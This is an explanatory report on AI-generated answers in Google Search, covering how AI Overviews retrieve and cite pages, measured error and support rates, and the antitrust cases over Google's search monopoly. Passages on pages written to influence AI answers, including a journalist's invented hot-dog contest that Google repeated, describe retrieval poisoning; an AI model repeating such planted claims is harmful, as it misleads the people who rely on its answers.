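# Generative AI in Search Engines: Wrong Answers and the Antitrust Cases over Google Search

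## What changes when a search engine writes the answer itself?

A general search engine answers queries on any subject by ranking pages from an index of the web. Google Search is by far the largest, and Microsoft's Bing is one of its rivals. Since 2023 both companies have added AI answers, which are replies to search queries written by a language model, a program that generates text. Google shows its AI answers above the links to more than two billion people a month, and some of the answers are wrong. In 2024 a US federal court also found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide how far Google may build AI into its search engine.

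### Search engines and language models

Most of a search engine's work happens before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The company sorts the copies into an index, a database of which words and subjects appear on which pages. When a query arrives, the engine retrieves matching pages from the index, ranks them by signals of relevance and quality, and displays the best on a results page. For years that page consisted mainly of adverts and the "ten blue links", each with a short extract. Over time Google added boxes such as a calculator, news stories and Wikipedia summaries, but these mostly displayed a calculation or text somebody else had written.

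The US District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies against Google, describes a language model as predicting the most likely next token in a sequence, where a token is a short word or part of one. Developers start with an untrained network of billions of adjustable numbers and train it on huge amounts of text, mostly from public web pages, until its predictions reflect that text. They then train it further on particular tasks, such as answering questions. If someone asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, the model can produce "1809" without consulting any page, because that continuation is probable. The same process can produce an equally fluent but false sentence on a subject that the training text barely covered, which engineers call a hallucination. The model also has no information about events after its training. Search companies reduce both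 problems by grounding, which means giving the model retrieved documents on which to base its answer.

When Google showed only links, it ranked pages that other people had written. With an AI answer, Google publishes its own claims, some of which appear on none of the pages it cites. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The AI answer included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. A list of links could also have led the parent to unsupported advice, but that advice would have come from a website the parent had chosen to open.

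An AI answer can draw on sources beyond the links beneath it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in Google's AI answers did not appear in the first page of results for the same query. The cited domains were on average more credible than those on the first page, but a reader who scans the links below the answer may never see the page behind a given claim.

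The evidence conflicts on whether users like the change. Google executives testified in the remedies hearing that people who use the AI answers search more and are more satisfied with their results, and that US queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the launch. A randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found no improvement in satisfaction. The experiment is better evidence of the feature's effect because it used random assignment, but it is only one experiment.

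### The products

Google has three AI products that are easy to confuse. AI Overviews are summaries written by a custom version of Google's Gemini model. They appear at the top of the ordinary results page after a normal query, without the user asking for one. AI Mode is a conversational form of search that replaces the list of links with an AI answer. People use it for more elaborate requests, and their queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to figures from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported by Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. The Gemini app is a separate chatbot that also writes code and makes images and video, and it uses Google Search when a question requires current facts. The distinction between AI Overviews and AI Mode is becoming less clear because Google joined them into one search experience in 2026, as Pichai (2026)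 announced in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

Microsoft, one of Google's rivals, has a chatbot called Copilot that turns the user's request into a query, sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and writes a reply from the results. OpenAI's ChatGPT started without search. OpenAI later added web results from outside suppliers, found them not good enough, and began building its own index. Perplexity, a smaller company, offers what it calls an answer engine, which returns a written answer with links in the text and a list of sources. Witnesses from several of these companies described chatbots and search engines as partly overlapping. Both can answer a factual question, but few people would use a search engine to draft a letter.

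The most useful distinction for studying errors is whether the user chose to consult an AI. People who open ChatGPT or the Gemini app have made that choice, but people who type a query into Google get an AI Overview whenever Google's systems trigger one. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these readers may not realise a machine wrote the text.

### Launch history and reach

In the same week of February 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, which later became the Gemini app, and Microsoft announced a version of Bing with a chatbot built in. Google also had an internal effort called Project Magi to bring generative AI into Search itself. It produced AI Overviews, which Google launched in 2024. The feature spread from seven countries that year to 229 countries and territories in 2025, and it reached France on 22 July 2026, according to L'Internaute's *AI Overviews* (2026). Google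 launched AI Mode in 2025 and expanded it around the world that October.

Use of Google's AI products has grown quickly since then. AI Mode had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Google's figures, cited in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, show that by May 2026 AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users and AI Overviews had passed 2.5 billion. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than one billion in the year to October 2026.

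All of these are Google's own numbers, and the daily and monthly counts are not comparable. The figure for AI Overviews includes everyone who saw one on a page they had opened for some other reason, so it measures reach more than demand. Some outside evidence on the chatbots comes from the measurement company Comscore, which put Gemini's share of US prompts across seven assistants at 30% in June 2026, up from 17% in January, while ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%. Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels.

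### Defaults and ways to avoid the answers

AI Overviews are on by default, and Google Search has no switch that removes all AI features. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) describes two workarounds. Users can add "-ai" to the end of a query to suppress the AI answer, but they have to type it every time, and it fails when the search is about AI. They can also choose the "Web" filter, which shows only links, and make it the default in Chrome. The filter also removes news stories and Wikipedia summaries, and Corbett could no longer use the search bar as a calculator. In France, L'Internaute told readers that they could disable AI Overviews and advised them to do so.

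Schools will soon face a starker choice. On 3 November 2026 Google announced that its AI tools and Google Search would both be off for school pupils' accounts until administrators turned them on, and that a school which declined the AI tools would lose Search as well, as ABC News reported in *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). The company had met an outcry in August after it switched on the Gemini chatbot for many pupils. The change takes effect in 2027, and pupils at a school that bans AI will then see a message that Search is unavailable, according to McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*. Parents and teachers were left frustrated and guessing at the company's motives, Carrillo (2026) wrote in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*

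Google argues that schools get "more choice, not less", and that its AI answers will guide pupils through problems step by step rather than give them quick answers to schoolwork. In *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, Tangermann (2026) rejects this defence because Google does not offer what many schools want, Search without AI, though he says it easily could. The Web filter already produces a page of links without an AI answer, which supports his claim. The limit on schools is therefore a product decision that has little to do with technical limits.

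### Error exposure

An error rate alone does not tell anyone how much damage AI answers do. A more useful quantity is error exposure, which combines how many people see wrong answers, how far they rely on them and what happens as a result. For a single type of query it is a product of four terms:

exposure per query = *a* × *w* × *r* × *h*

Here *a* is the share of queries that bring up an AI answer, *w* is the share of those answers that are wrong, *r* is the share of wrong answers that readers rely on, and *h* is the average harm when they do. If AI answers appear on 20% of queries, 10% of them are wrong and readers act on half of the wrong ones, then readers act on a wrong answer in one query out of a hundred. If Google halved the error rate but showed AI answers twice as often, that figure would not change. This could happen, since Google's head of Search, Elizabeth Reid, testified that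 she expected the share of queries with an AI Overview to keep rising.

The share of searches that return an AI Overview varies widely with the query. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The figure was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Agnoli and colleagues got one for 96.4% of their health questions. Neither study measured the rate across all Google searches. Trending queries over-represent whatever is in the news, while the health questions came from a set designed for testing chatbots and had a median length of 31 words, far longer than a typical search.

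Measuring *w* is harder because researchers have to decide what counts as wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews, but a claim can be true even if the cited page does not contain it. Agnoli and colleagues used marking schemes written by doctors, some of which named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to watch for. In those cases, 22.2% of the AI answers contained such a claim. That percentage does not describe all health answers, because it comes only from questions where a doctor had foreseen a particular error.

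As for *r*, Agnoli and colleagues cite research finding that people who get an AI Overview click on fewer links and rarely check it against its sources. The last term, *h*, ranges from almost nothing for a wrong film release date to serious injury for a wrong dose of medicine.

The terms also tend to be correlated, which makes overall averages misleading. Suppose that 95 of every 100 queries are trivial, with an AI answer on 10% of them and no harm from mistakes. The other five concern health, with an AI answer on 96% of them and one unit of harm from each mistake that a reader acts on. If *w* and *r* are the same for all queries, they can be left out of the comparison. Multiplying the average appearance rate (14.3%) by the average harm (0.05) gives about 0.7 units per 100 queries. Calculating each type of query separately and adding the results gives 4.8, nearly seven times as much. Google's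 answers could therefore have a low error rate overall even if exposure in medicine is high.

### Monopoly, and why dominance matters

US antitrust law allows a company to gain and keep a monopoly because customers prefer its product. But Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on monopolies, forbids a company from keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals. In 2024, a court held that Google had done this through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers.

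Google's dominance makes errors more serious because a fault in its system reaches most of the people who search. It may also weaken the pressure to fix the fault, because a search engine with strong rivals would risk losing users over bad answers. In 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and no new one had entered the market. Chatbots put some competitive pressure on Google. The court noted that tens of millions of people were asking them for information they used to get from search engines, although chatbots were not yet close to replacing those engines.

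The concern for competition is that Google's power in search could give it power in AI. A chatbot needs good search results to answer factual questions. A Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat those results as fact, so poor results lead directly to poor replies. Google has the most queries to learn from and can put its own AI answers on its results page. It sells other companies a service for grounding their models in its search results, but the Gemini app receives parts of Google's search features that those customers cannot buy.

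## How is an AI answer made, and where does it go wrong?

Google's software first decides whether to show an AI answer. It then turns the user's query into one or more searches, retrieves pages, passes text from them to a language model, and attaches links to what the model writes. Each step has its own typical errors, and an early error often reaches the final answer because later steps rely on the output of earlier ones. Google discloses only part of this process, and most public knowledge of it comes from testimony in the antitrust case, Google's guides and outside tests.

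### Why the model needs search results

Without search, a language model can give wrong answers even on subjects that its training text covered. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that a model does not store the text exactly, so it can lose details. It also cannot report anything that happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Retraining takes weeks or months and is expensive, so developers cannot use it to keep a model up to date with the news. A model that lacks a fact may still answer. A Microsoft witness testified that a model without access to search will still generate the most satisfying reply it can.

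Google made a public error of this kind in February 2023, when it first showed its chatbot Bard. In a promotional demonstration, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers using a telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply after the mistake became known. The cause of the error is uncertain. NASA had announced in 2022 that Webb had taken its own first image of such a planet, so the model may have slightly changed the wording of a true claim rather than invented a fact. Google said the error showed the need for rigorous testing, and it gave Bard to outside testers before opening it to the public.

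Google and its rivals now try to reduce such errors by grounding their models in outside sources. In the most common method, retrieval-augmented generation, the software looks up the user's question in a database such as a search index. It then adds the results to the model's input and instructs the model to use them, so the answer depends on what the search returns.

### Deciding whether to answer

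Google's head of Search, Elizabeth Reid, testified that an AI Overview appears when Google thinks it is "both high quality information and a net add to the page". The decision depends partly on signals from the search results. Google does not publish the thresholds, but Xu and colleagues inferred some of the pattern from their trending queries. An AI Overview appeared for 84.3% of queries that began with "how" and 47.9% of those that began with "who". Among queries not phrased as questions, one appeared for 3.4% of two-word queries and 38.7% of those with six or more words. By topic, the rate was 7.5% for politics, 26.6% for health and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure.

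The typical failure at this step is answering a query that makes no sense or has no good answer on the web. Wrongly withholding an AI answer does little harm, because the user still gets links. Outsiders can't easily tell how well Google's filter works. Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often AI Overviews appeared in a topic and how many of their claims lacked support, so topics where Google rarely shows them are not clearly safer. But that comparison covers only 19 topics, and the filter could still be stopping many bad answers to individual queries.

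### Rewriting the query

Copilot turns the user's request into a single query, but Google often uses query fan-out, in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. Google (2026) gives an example in its current guide for website owners, first released in May. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might be "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn".

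Fan-out helps when no single page covers the whole question, but the new searches can drop part of it. Suppose the user had added that their dog eats the grass. A search for "best herbicides for lawns" leaves out the dog, and the pages it finds could be accurate in general but dangerous for this user's dog. This kind of error is hard to spot because the response is a good answer to a slightly different question. Google lists misinterpreted queries among the main reasons for wrong AI Overviews.

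Fan-out may also explain why many of the sites cited in AI Overviews are missing from the first page of ordinary results, since a page could rank highly for one of the extra searches and poorly for the original query. Xu and colleagues instead take this as a sign that Google selects sources for AI Overviews by a separate mechanism. The missing sources averaged 0.758 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, slightly higher than the 0.724 average for cited sources that did appear on the first page.

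### Retrieving pages

The remedies court found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a proprietary system called FastSearch, which uses a set of ranking signals named RankEmbed to give the model a short ranked list of web results. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality than the fully ranked ones. The finding concerns Gemini models in general and may not apply fully to AI Overviews, which Google says rely on its core ranking systems.

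An error from May 2024 shows how retrieval goes wrong. Google had just brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and users began to post strange answers on social media. According to Fortune (2024), one answer began, "Eating the right rocks can be good for you because they contain minerals". Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed a version that suggested eating one to three rocks a day, and traced the idea to the satirical newspaper The Onion.

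Google explained the error in a blog post, *AI Overviews: About last week*. Almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any websites discussed the question seriously. Engineers call such a gap a data void. A geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website, and Google's system retrieved that copy. The AI Overview summarised the page faithfully and linked to it, so the system's mistakes were retrieving a joke and answering the question at all.

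Another AI Overview advised adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* traced this to a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. A data void is a less likely explanation here, since cooks have written plenty of serious advice about pizza and better pages were probably available to Google's system. Google defended forums as a source of authentic, first-hand information but conceded that some posts are sarcastic or deliberately provocative. A person reading the original thread could probably tell the post was a joke, but a sentence lifted from it looks like an ordinary cooking tip.

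Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, drew less on satire, and limited user-written content in answers where it could mislead. It also stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of query where they hadn't helped, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health queries. These changes affect when Google gives an AI answer and which pages it uses, the steps where the rocks and glue errors arose. Google also said that many of the worst screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. It reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers content such as harmful or obscene text, so it isn't a measure of ordinary factual mistakes.

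Later evidence on social media sources is mixed. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 41.4% of links on the first page of results. Reddit accounted for less than 1%. These findings are consistent with Google's stated limits on user-written content, but without a similar measurement from early 2024, we can't tell whether the limits caused them. The AI company Oumi tested different queries and found that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites. Popular Science, in *Study: Google's AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour*, reported that Facebook appeared in 7% of the inaccurate answers and 5% of the accurate ones. The gap is small and might reflect the subjects for which Google cites Facebook.

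### Pages written by AI, and pages written for it

Retrieval can also return pages that another language model wrote. If such a page contains a hallucination, a grounded answer can repeat it and link to the page, which makes the claim look well founded. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI products cite such pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English-language questions, 280 about the environment and the rest about politics or health. All the questions came from collections of questions that people had asked chatbots.

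The 2,848 replies cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, which they checked with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. Pangram classed 3,056 pages, or about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. Copilot cited such pages most often, at about 28% of its sources, followed by Gemini at 15%, Perplexity at 9% and ChatGPT at 7%.

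The true share is probably higher than 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts of known origin, half of them written by humans. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it also missed 31% of the AI-generated pages among those cited, and never flagged human writing, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because the 105 articles came from news, lifestyle, entertainment and technology sites, while many of the cited pages were from government or scientific sites.

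Google and its rivals could not solve the problem by blocking a few bad websites, because the flagged pages came from 1,754 web domains, and two-thirds of those domains had only one flagged page. The domains included Reddit, the Times of India and a US government archive of medical papers. AI-generated pages can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether these were. They also tested the Gemini chatbot rather than AI Overviews, so the result does not give a rate for Google's results page. By October 2026 Google was telling website owners to fact-check AI-generated content by hand before publishing it, including titles and image descriptions, according to *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026).

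Some people write pages to influence AI answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite a report of brands that published AI-generated lists of the "best" products and ranked themselves first. Popular Science describes a hypothetical case in which someone posts false history on several blogs and inflates the blogs' traffic until an AI Overview picks up the claim. People have an incentive to influence AI answers because a mention in one can be worth money. The trade press covers Google's technical documents partly as advice on getting cited, as Montti (2026) does in *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages*.

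Google's spam policy forbids making pages for every variation of a query, including fan-out searches, when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. A Google spokesperson said the company's AI features use the same protections that keep most spam out of ordinary results. Even so, one planted page may do more damage in an AI answer than in a list of links, because the answer can repeat the page's claim as if it were Google's own.

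### Writing from the extracts

Once the software has retrieved pages, it selects the relevant text and gives it to the model. A Perplexity executive said in court that his company's system finds sources, retrieves short extracts from them, ranks the extracts, and uses language models to combine them into a reply. The model therefore works from extracts, which can lack a date, heading or qualification that appears on the full page.

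Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used another language model to check each one against the cited pages. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and, after resolving their disagreements, judged 98 correct. The study's examples show several ways an Overview can go wrong even when its sources are good.

Sometimes the model's text contradicts its source. One AI Overview described Artemis II, NASA's crewed mission of April 2026, as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. A reader could not have detected the mistake from the AI Overview alone.

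Other errors come from combining sources. An AI Overview about the 2026 Oscars gave the correct date but took the ceremony's end time, around 10:30 p.m., from a page about the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues' checker counted this claim as vaguely supported because another source gave the show's usual length, so their total of unsupported claims leaves out some doubtful combinations like this one. Sources can also disagree. The pages cited in another AI Overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to both 2023 and 2024, and the overview gave 2024 without mentioning the conflict.

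The most common problem was a claim that appeared on none of the cited pages. For example, an AI Overview about the Coachella music festival included the claim that readers could buy tickets from a company called AXS, which no cited page mentioned. Such additions were 2.6 times as common as direct contradictions. Google wrote in 2024 that AI Overviews show only information "backed up by top web results" and generally do not hallucinate as other products might. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this claim was too strong, though some of the apparent additions may have come from social media pages that Xu and colleagues did not collect. Google is more candid on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, where it warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

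The text can also vary from one attempt to the next. Popular Science notes that a wrong answer may become right when the user repeats the same search. This makes individual errors hard to reproduce and therefore hard to investigate.

### Attaching the links

A page linked under an AI answer may not be the source of the sentence it appears to support. Google explained in an earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, that its models identify more supporting pages while generating the response. Some links may therefore lead to pages that Google found after it had chosen the main sources. The likely failure is a link to a page that covers the right subject but doesn't contain the particular claim.

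A claim can be true even when the linked page doesn't match it. Xu and colleagues found that, for weather queries, AI Overviews took temperatures and wind speeds from Google's own data feeds while linking to weather websites. Those websites change constantly, so a reader who followed the link later would find different numbers even if the AI Overview had been correct when Google produced it. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no links at all in 252 of their 2,848 replies, which they take as a sign that the chatbots sometimes answer from training alone.

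Google recently made the links easier to check through changes that Hema Budaraju, a Google vice president, announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026). Google began placing links directly beside the text they relate to, and on a computer it shows the name of the site or page when the user hovers over a link, according to 9to5Google's *Google making links in AI Mode and AI Overviews*. These changes help readers verify a sentence but do not make it more accurate.

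In November 2026 Google also published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which covers how it chooses links, how it checks responses and links for accuracy, and what website owners can do if an AI answer misattributes their content (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*). Xu and colleagues collected their answers seven months earlier, so their results cannot show how well Google's checks work now.

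### How the errors combine

A simple calculation shows how errors at different steps add up. The numbers here are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose that retrieval yields an adequate page for 95% of queries. Suppose also that, when the model has an adequate page, it reports the page faithfully 95% of the time. The share of answers that are both well sourced and faithful is then:

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%

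Out of 1,000 queries, 50 have no adequate page and about 48 have one that the model misreports. A perfect model would eliminate the 48 errors, but the other 50 queries would still lack an adequate page, so the share of correct answers could not rise above 95%. For example, a faithful summary of the article about eating rocks would still tell people to eat rocks. On harder subjects, where retrieval might succeed only 80% of the time, the limit would be 80%.

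Fan-out can make the problem worse. If an answer needs facts from three separate searches, each with a 95% chance of success, all three succeed only about 86% of the time. If the model then reports those facts faithfully 95% of the time, the overall success rate falls to about 81%. These figures assume that the searches fail independently. One good page may cover several parts of the question, so the real loss could be smaller.

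A better model can still reduce the harm from bad retrieval. It might recognise satire, search again with different words, or decline to answer. It might also supply the right fact from its training data, though that brings back the outdated knowledge and hallucination that grounding was meant to solve. But if an event happened after the model's training cutoff and the web has no reliable page on it, even a better model has no source for the fact.

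Better retrieval would not prevent every wrong answer, because the model can misreport a good page. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of an AI Overview's sources and how faithfully its claims matched them. An AI Overview could therefore cite only credible websites and still make claims that do not appear on any of them.

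## How often are the answers wrong?

Published error rates for AI answers range from under 10% to more than 60%. The tests used different questions, products and definitions of error, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

### Correct, supported and complete

An AI answer is correct if it gives the true answer to the question. It is supported if the linked pages confirm its claims. It is complete if it contains everything a non-expert needs to avoid being misled.

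An AI answer can match its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, and put himself first in the results. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. The New York Times described the episode in an article that the Miami Herald also ran, as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*.

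Completeness is harder to judge than accuracy. The US non-profit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, asked Google's AI features 36 questions about Rosalind Franklin's part in the discovery of DNA's structure. Its *Google Search* (2026) reports that most answers correctly named her X-ray work. Only one mentioned the systemic reasons why she didn't get credit for it, though the others contained nothing false.

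To measure correctness, researchers need questions with known answers, so they tend to use trivia. They can check support for any query by comparing the answer with the pages it links to. Judging completeness usually takes a person who knows the subject, so those tests tend to be small.

### The Oumi analysis

The most widely quoted figures come from the AI company Oumi, which tested AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. The newspaper published the results in April 2026. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. Each question has one short answer, such as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum.

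Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi's software entered each question into Google through an automated browser. If an AI Overview appeared, the software took a screenshot, converted it to text and collected the passages the Overview linked to. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then compared the Overview with the reference answer, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked every claim in the Overview against the collected passages.

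AI Overviews were wrong 15% of the time in the first round and 9% in the second, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Some errors came from poor sources. Google's answer said the Marley museum opened in 1987 rather than 1986, and one of the linked pages gave both years. In other cases Google found the right page but gave an answer that contradicted it. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it replied that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him.

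The Times puts the two rounds in October and February, while Webb says only late 2025 and early 2026. Both call the earlier model Gemini 2, probably a loose name for version 2.5, which Google's chatbot was already using by mid-2025. In the later round, Google's search engine was probably running Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

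Support moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. The Times reported that 37% of correct answers were not fully supported in the first round and 56% in the second. On that description, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported would be:

first round: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 54%

second round: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40%

Webb's breakdown shows that this description isn't quite right, because the 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, including the wrong ones. Both figures come from only 158 questions for which Oumi had usable answers in both rounds.

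| Answers to the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers, the unsupported share rose from about 42% to about 60%. The mix-up makes little difference to the main conclusion, since 52% and 38% are close to 54% and 40%.

The small sample matters more, because the gain in accuracy on these 158 questions is only about eight answers and could be chance. The drop in full support is about 22 answers. If we treat the two rounds as independent samples, that is roughly two and a half times the typical random fluctuation, so the drop is probably real.

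Oumi's larger sample for Gemini 3 covers only 1,609 AI Overviews, or 37% of the 4,326 questions, because Oumi kept only those where every link led to a specific passage that its software could find. Of these, 91% were correct, and 39% were both correct and fully supported. Random error on the 91% is about 1.4 percentage points either way, but the answers Oumi left out could have been better or worse than the ones it kept.

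Oumi's definitions of "correct" and "unsupported" also affect how to read the results. It counted an AI Overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it added something false, so the 91% figure is generous. It counted a claim as unsupported if the linked passages didn't contain it, even if the claim appeared elsewhere on the same page. Webb concedes that Google's model may have used text outside those passages. The Times wrote that the linked websites did not completely support the answers, but Oumi had checked only the linked passages.

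### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. According to Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Google also objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another.

Wrong reference answers mostly make Google's error rate look higher than it is, because Oumi's software would mark a true answer as false. The effect is probably modest. Google's own version of the benchmark has about a quarter of the questions, with fact-checked answers, and Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on it are within about three points of their scores on the original. If three points of the 9% error rate came from errors in the benchmark, AI Overviews would still have been wrong 6% of the time.

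The objection that the questions aren't typical is stronger, but it doesn't show whether the 9% is too high or too low for ordinary searches. OpenAI kept only questions that had caused at least one of its older models to hallucinate, so SimpleQA is harder than ordinary trivia. In other ways it is easier than real searching. Every question has a single undisputed answer that doesn't change over time, and the question writers found the answers by browsing the web, so a search engine should do well. Real users also ask about this morning's news or ask questions based on a mistake. The 9% is therefore an error rate for difficult trivia and can't be taken as the rate for Google searches in general.

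The figures for support are less certain than those for accuracy. To measure accuracy, GPT-5 only had to decide whether an AI Overview matched a known answer, which is fairly easy. Judging whether a passage supports a claim, as HallOumi did, is harder. Oumi's staff checked HallOumi's verdicts by hand on 25 accurate AI Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Error rates that low couldn't account for a drop of 14 points, but 25 Overviews are too few to rule out higher rates. Oumi also sells tools based on the same technology, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers need checking.

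In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without search. Google said that AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. If Google's questions were comparable with Oumi's, search removed about two-thirds of the errors. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the complaint about atypical questions "somewhat valid" but defended Oumi's use of the ordinary search page, because Google offers researchers no more controlled way to test the product.

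### Support on queries people actually typed

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial questions by studying 7,583 AI Overviews from trending queries. They tested whether the cited pages supported the answers, not whether the answers were true. Unlike Oumi, they compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

The pages stated 84.6% of the claims outright and supported another 4.4% in broader terms. The remaining 11.0% were unsupported: 7.0% appeared on none of the pages, 2.7% were contradicted by a page, and 1.4% were claims on which the pages disagreed.

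An 11% rate for claims means a much higher rate for whole answers, because the average AI Overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of being supported, the share of AI Overviews with no unsupported claim would be:

0.89¹³ ≈ 22%

The actual share was 41.9%, so unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers. Half of the AI Overviews had at least 93% of their claims supported by the pages, while 2.7% had fewer than half supported.

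Oumi's figure for answers that were correct and fully supported was very similar, at 39%, but this is partly a coincidence. Oumi found only 67% of individual claims supported, against 89% for Xu and colleagues. However, the AI Overviews Oumi tested averaged just three claims each, so they had fewer chances to include an unsupported one. Oumi compared claims with passages rather than whole pages, which probably explains much of the gap in claim support, and its harder questions may explain some of the rest.

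The true rate of unsupported claims could be well below 11%, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so 5.3% is best treated as a minimum. Changes in weather data also lowered the share of climate claims counted as supported, which was only 48%.

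Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter standards where mistakes are dangerous. But the health sample was small, with only 74 AI Overviews, and just over half of the trending queries were about sport.

AI Overviews cite more credible sources on average than the first page of results only when every link on that page is counted (0.732 against 0.611). When Xu and colleagues compared results query by query, the top link scored 0.777 and the AI Overview's sources 0.740. The top three links also scored slightly higher than the AI Overview's sources. Someone who used to open the first result and now reads the AI Overview is therefore not getting more credible sources. The credibility scale, which combines expert and public ratings of news sites, covers only 60% of the cited links. An alternative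 measure, based on how news sites link to one another, showed no significant difference between AI Overviews and the first page.

### Answers about the news

Questions about news are harder than trivia questions because the right answers change. The largest test of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and journalists rated 2,709 replies in 14 languages.

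They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. Sourcing problems, such as missing links and links that didn't support the claim, were the most common, at 31%. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%. These are the same measures as before (support, correctness and completeness), and support was again the weakest.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, about twice the rate of any other assistant. Nearly all of the difference was in sourcing, where Gemini had problems in 72% of replies and the others in 15% to 24%. The four assistants had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%, so the 76% figure does not mean that Gemini got far more facts wrong than the others.

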